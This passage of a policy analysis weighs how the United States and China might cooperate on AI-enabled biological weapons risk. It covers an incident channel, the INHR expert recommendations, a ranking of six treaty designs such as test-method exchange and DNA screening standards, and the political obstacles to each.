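The evidence that Bessent raised biological weapons is thin. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, carrying a report from Turkey's Anadolu Agency, paraphrases him as wanting protocols for critical threats, including the spread of biological weapons to non-state actors. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* quotes him directly from a television interview the same day. In the quoted passage he named "uncontrollable agents", "non-state actors" and "cyber non-state actors", but not biology. Yeni Şafak also mentions biological weapons, but it too draws on Anadolu, so it is not independent confirmation.

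Bessent may have mentioned biology in another part of the interview, or a reporter may have expanded on the phrase "non-state actors". Either way, the reports describe a subject he wanted to discuss next and do not establish that China agreed to discuss it. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi did speak of jointly guarding against the misuse of AI, which covers biological misuse but also fraud and hacking.

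The incident channel does not yet clearly cover biology either. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody has said which incidents would trigger it or what each side would have to tell the other. The analysts VOA interviewed mostly had cyber incidents in mind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the channel covered only such harm, a government would report a biological attack but not a flaw that might lead to one.

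A better trigger for biology would be a flaw that affects both countries. Suppose an American evaluator finds a way around the filters on American models that also works on several Chinese ones. Washington could warn Beijing privately, and each government could tell its own developers to repair their filters. Neither would have to accuse the other or name a user. The first message should contain only what developers need to fix the flaw, in case an official passes it to a weapons programme.

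Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, says each government first needs a rule that makes large AI companies report serious incidents to it, a threshold for telling the other government, and technical staff to run the channel between them. California's law sends incident reports to a state office, which has no part in this channel.

### Twenty recommendations from experts

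Chinese and American experts have agreed on a text about AI and biology, though their governments have not. The text, INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), came out of a track-two dialogue, in which experts talk without speaking for their governments. INHR, an organisation based in Geneva and the United States, runs the dialogue with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. The dialogue mainly covers military AI, and its participants come from 13 countries, including Russia and India.

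A working group on AI and biology first met in May 2024. By December 2025 it had produced 20 recommendations, which 14 organisations endorsed. The Chinese endorsers include Tianjin University's biosafety centre and a plant science laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The American endorsers include the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Council on Strategic Risks. St Petersburg State University also endorsed the recommendations, but no frontier AI developer did.

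| Design | Points that support it | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting AI measures in national reports | 19 and 20: a national contact point and regular sharing of information on threats | Any mention of BWC or Resolution 1540 reports |
| Exchanging test methods | 5 to 8: tests for dangerous abilities, government red-teaming and shared best practices | Particular tests or thresholds |
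| Common screening standard | 16: rules for DNA suppliers, their customers and makers of benchtop machines | A single standard for all countries |
| Treaty acknowledgement of a code | 4 and 17: codes of conduct, and expert support for the BWC | A request that BWC members back a code |
| Mutual recognition of evaluations | 8, indirectly: standardised tests would have to come first | Recognition of another country's results |
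| Binding protocol with inspections | 18, at most: dialogue on possible international agreements | Verification and inspections |

The support is strongest for testing. Under point 6, governments should "require" regular safety evaluations for the most serious risks and consider what should happen when a model shows a dangerous ability. Point 7 adds the useful precaution that testers should use safe substitute experiments where a real one could create a dangerous organism. Under point 8, evaluators should test models together with the robots and tools that people connect to them.

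Open-weight models were evidently harder to agree on, since Point 10 asks governments only to "consider" when limits on publishing them might be appropriate. A footnote to Point 4 calls the Tianjin Guidelines a useful precedent. American organisations endorsed that wording less than a year before their government tried to delete the guidelines from the BWC draft, so a country's experts can accept wording that its government later rejects.

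The text does not mention Article X or export controls. Taking a side on either would probably have driven away the American or the Chinese endorsers. The text also says almost nothing about state weapons programmes beyond reaffirming the norm against biological weapons. Points 16 and 20 concern malicious actors and counter-terrorism. A government could carry out all 20 points while its own military laboratory violated the BWC.

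The endorsements are therefore a modest sign of what Beijing might tolerate. A Chinese state university would probably not sign a text that its government strongly disliked, and Tianjin University's earlier guidelines became a Chinese proposal in Geneva. But a government can tolerate an expert paper without committing itself to anything. According to the paper, the working group's members took part as individuals, and the recommendations do not necessarily reflect every participant's views.

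### Six designs against the tests

In the next table, a *mild* objection could probably be resolved by careful wording. A *strong* objection means that the design conflicts with a government's stated policy or with what it is likely to see as a vital security interest. The ratings and the ranking are inferences from the record above. Neither government has published a view on all six designs.

| Rank | Design | Forum | Binding force | Disclosure | Control | Benefits |
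|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reporting AI measures in national reports | None | None | Both, mild | None | None |
| 2 | Exchanging test methods | None | None | Both, mild | Both, mild | None |
| 3 | Common screening standard | None | US, mild | Both, mild | Both, mild | China, mild |
| 4 | Treaty acknowledgement of a code | US, mild | None | Both, mild | China, mild | China, mild |
| 5 | Mutual recognition of evaluations | None | US, mild | Both, strong | Both, strong | China, mild |
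| 6 | Binding protocol with inspections | None | US, strong | US, strong; China, mild | Both, strong | US, mild |

Reporting comes first because neither government needs the other's permission to do it. Washington could report its testing agreements and its DNA screening policy, and Beijing could report its filing rules for AI services and its Biosecurity Law. Other treaty members could then ask, for instance, whether China's tests measure how much AI models help users grow a virus.

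Bessent has publicly supported exchanging test methods, though many tests of biological ability are themselves sensitive. The two sides could avoid most of this difficulty by testing models that anyone can download. Each would choose one open-weight model from its own country, and both would run their own tests on the two models and compare the results. Neither would have to show the other an unreleased model. If an American institute found a model dangerous and a Chinese institute found it safe, they would learn that at least one of their tests was poor.

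The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be the natural choice for the American part. China's closest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions formed in 2025. The leaders' mandate could be one sentence: "The two sides will exchange methods for testing whether AI models could help non-state actors acquire biological or chemical weapons." It would not require anyone to publish results or delay a model, or either government to discuss its own laboratories.

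The screening standard and the code draw the same number of mild objections, but the standard ranks higher because the United States and China could adopt it with a few willing countries, while every BWC member would have to agree on the code's wording. Screening is also better established in both countries. In the first version, each government could test its own suppliers and share only the overall pass rate. A laboratory in a third country, perhaps Singapore or Switzerland, could hold the common test sequences so that neither government controlled them.

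The United States might accept a sentence that "takes note" of an AI code if American universities and companies had helped write the code. The dispute over the Tianjin Guidelines suggests that it would be less likely to accept a code named after a Chinese city. Even if both governments agreed, Iran or Russia could block the sentence for unrelated reasons.

Under mutual recognition, an American regulator would accept a Chinese evaluator's finding that a Chinese model was safe enough, and vice versa. For these findings to be credible, evaluators would need to show the other side how they had tested the model and what access they had to it. Bessent calls some Chinese models "dangerous" and says they are being used in cyberattacks, so his government seems unlikely to rely on a Chinese finding. China would have similar doubts about an American one.

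A protocol is the design that Beijing and Washington are least likely to accept, even though China supports verification. Washington still resists binding rules, and adding AI developers to the sites that inspectors could visit would give both governments another reason to refuse.

The ranking reflects only what the two governments might accept. Neither reporting nor exchanging test methods would stop anyone directly, but a screening standard could stop a dangerous order at any supplier that applied it. A drafter should therefore secure the first two quickly and put most of the negotiating effort into the screening standard.

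### Reasons to expect less

This ranking may be too optimistic, even about the designs at the top. In its yearly compliance reports, the State Department has long accused China of biological work with possible military uses. It also says the United States cannot determine whether China eliminated a past weapons programme, as the BWC requires. China denies ever having had one, and Chinese officials have made their own accusations about American military laboratories.

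If Washington believes its own reports, it has a reason to withhold test methods that could guide a weapons programme. The two sides can reduce this risk by exchanging only tests of how much AI models help novices. A state programme already has trained scientists and would gain little from learning what beginners get wrong. The exchange should exclude tests of how much models help experts, even though those tests address the worse danger.

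American restrictions on Chinese biotechnology are a more practical obstacle. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports of some advanced laboratory instruments, partly because they produce data that could train biological AI models. In December 2025 Congress passed the BIOSECURE Act as part of a defence law. The act bars federal agencies from buying equipment and services from listed foreign biotechnology companies, limits what the agencies' contractors and grant recipients can buy, and gives the White House budget office a year to publish the list.

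These restrictions could undercut a screening standard. Suppose a Chinese DNA supplier pays for better software, passes the common test and then appears on the list because of its military ties. It would lose much of its American business, and other Chinese suppliers would see little point in meeting the standard. The United States can keep the restrictions, but it should separate the screening certificate from the list and say so publicly. A listed company could then still use its certificate to win customers in Europe or Asia.

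Neither government wants to slow AI development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Trump as saying the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Chinese leaders and state-backed media criticised warnings from Anthropic's chief executive as fearmongering meant to benefit America. This reluctance is less of an obstacle to biological safeguards than to a general pause, since a developer can filter requests for weapons help without slowing the training of its next model. But it makes a joint rule on delaying releases unlikely, because each government would worry that a rival's model would launch during its own 30-day wait.

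VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The events around Shenzhen give his view some support. Three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

Trump may also find it harder to keep promises now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November, according to one analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Because the AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks, a new tariff dispute could interrupt both.

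### What would change the ranking

The exchange of test methods would move to first place if both governments published a list of shared AI risks that named biological weapons. A joint test of an open-weight model would be even better evidence, because officials would have had to settle practical questions of access and secrecy. If the dialogue covers only cyber incidents and military AI through 2027, the exchange should fall below screening.

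Screening would be easier for both governments to accept if Congress passed a law covering all DNA suppliers and China published a national rule for comparing sequences and vetting customers. Each government would then be asking the other to accept something it already required at home. Washington would make screening harder to accept if it put China's main DNA suppliers on the American list.

The BWC Working Group's last session in December 2026 will provide the first evidence of whether Beijing and Washington could accept the code. If the United States and China settle their dispute over the Tianjin sentence, negotiating wording on an AI code will become much easier. If the session collapses, the code's sponsors should seek co-sponsors outside the consensus process.

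Mutual recognition could become realistic after American and Chinese evaluators had spent several years passing the same proficiency tests, run by an organisation that neither country controlled. A protocol would require Washington to change its policy first, and then China to show that it would accept intrusive inspections when they were actually offered. An attack clearly aided by AI could bring both about much faster, but it might equally lead each government to blame the other and end the talks.
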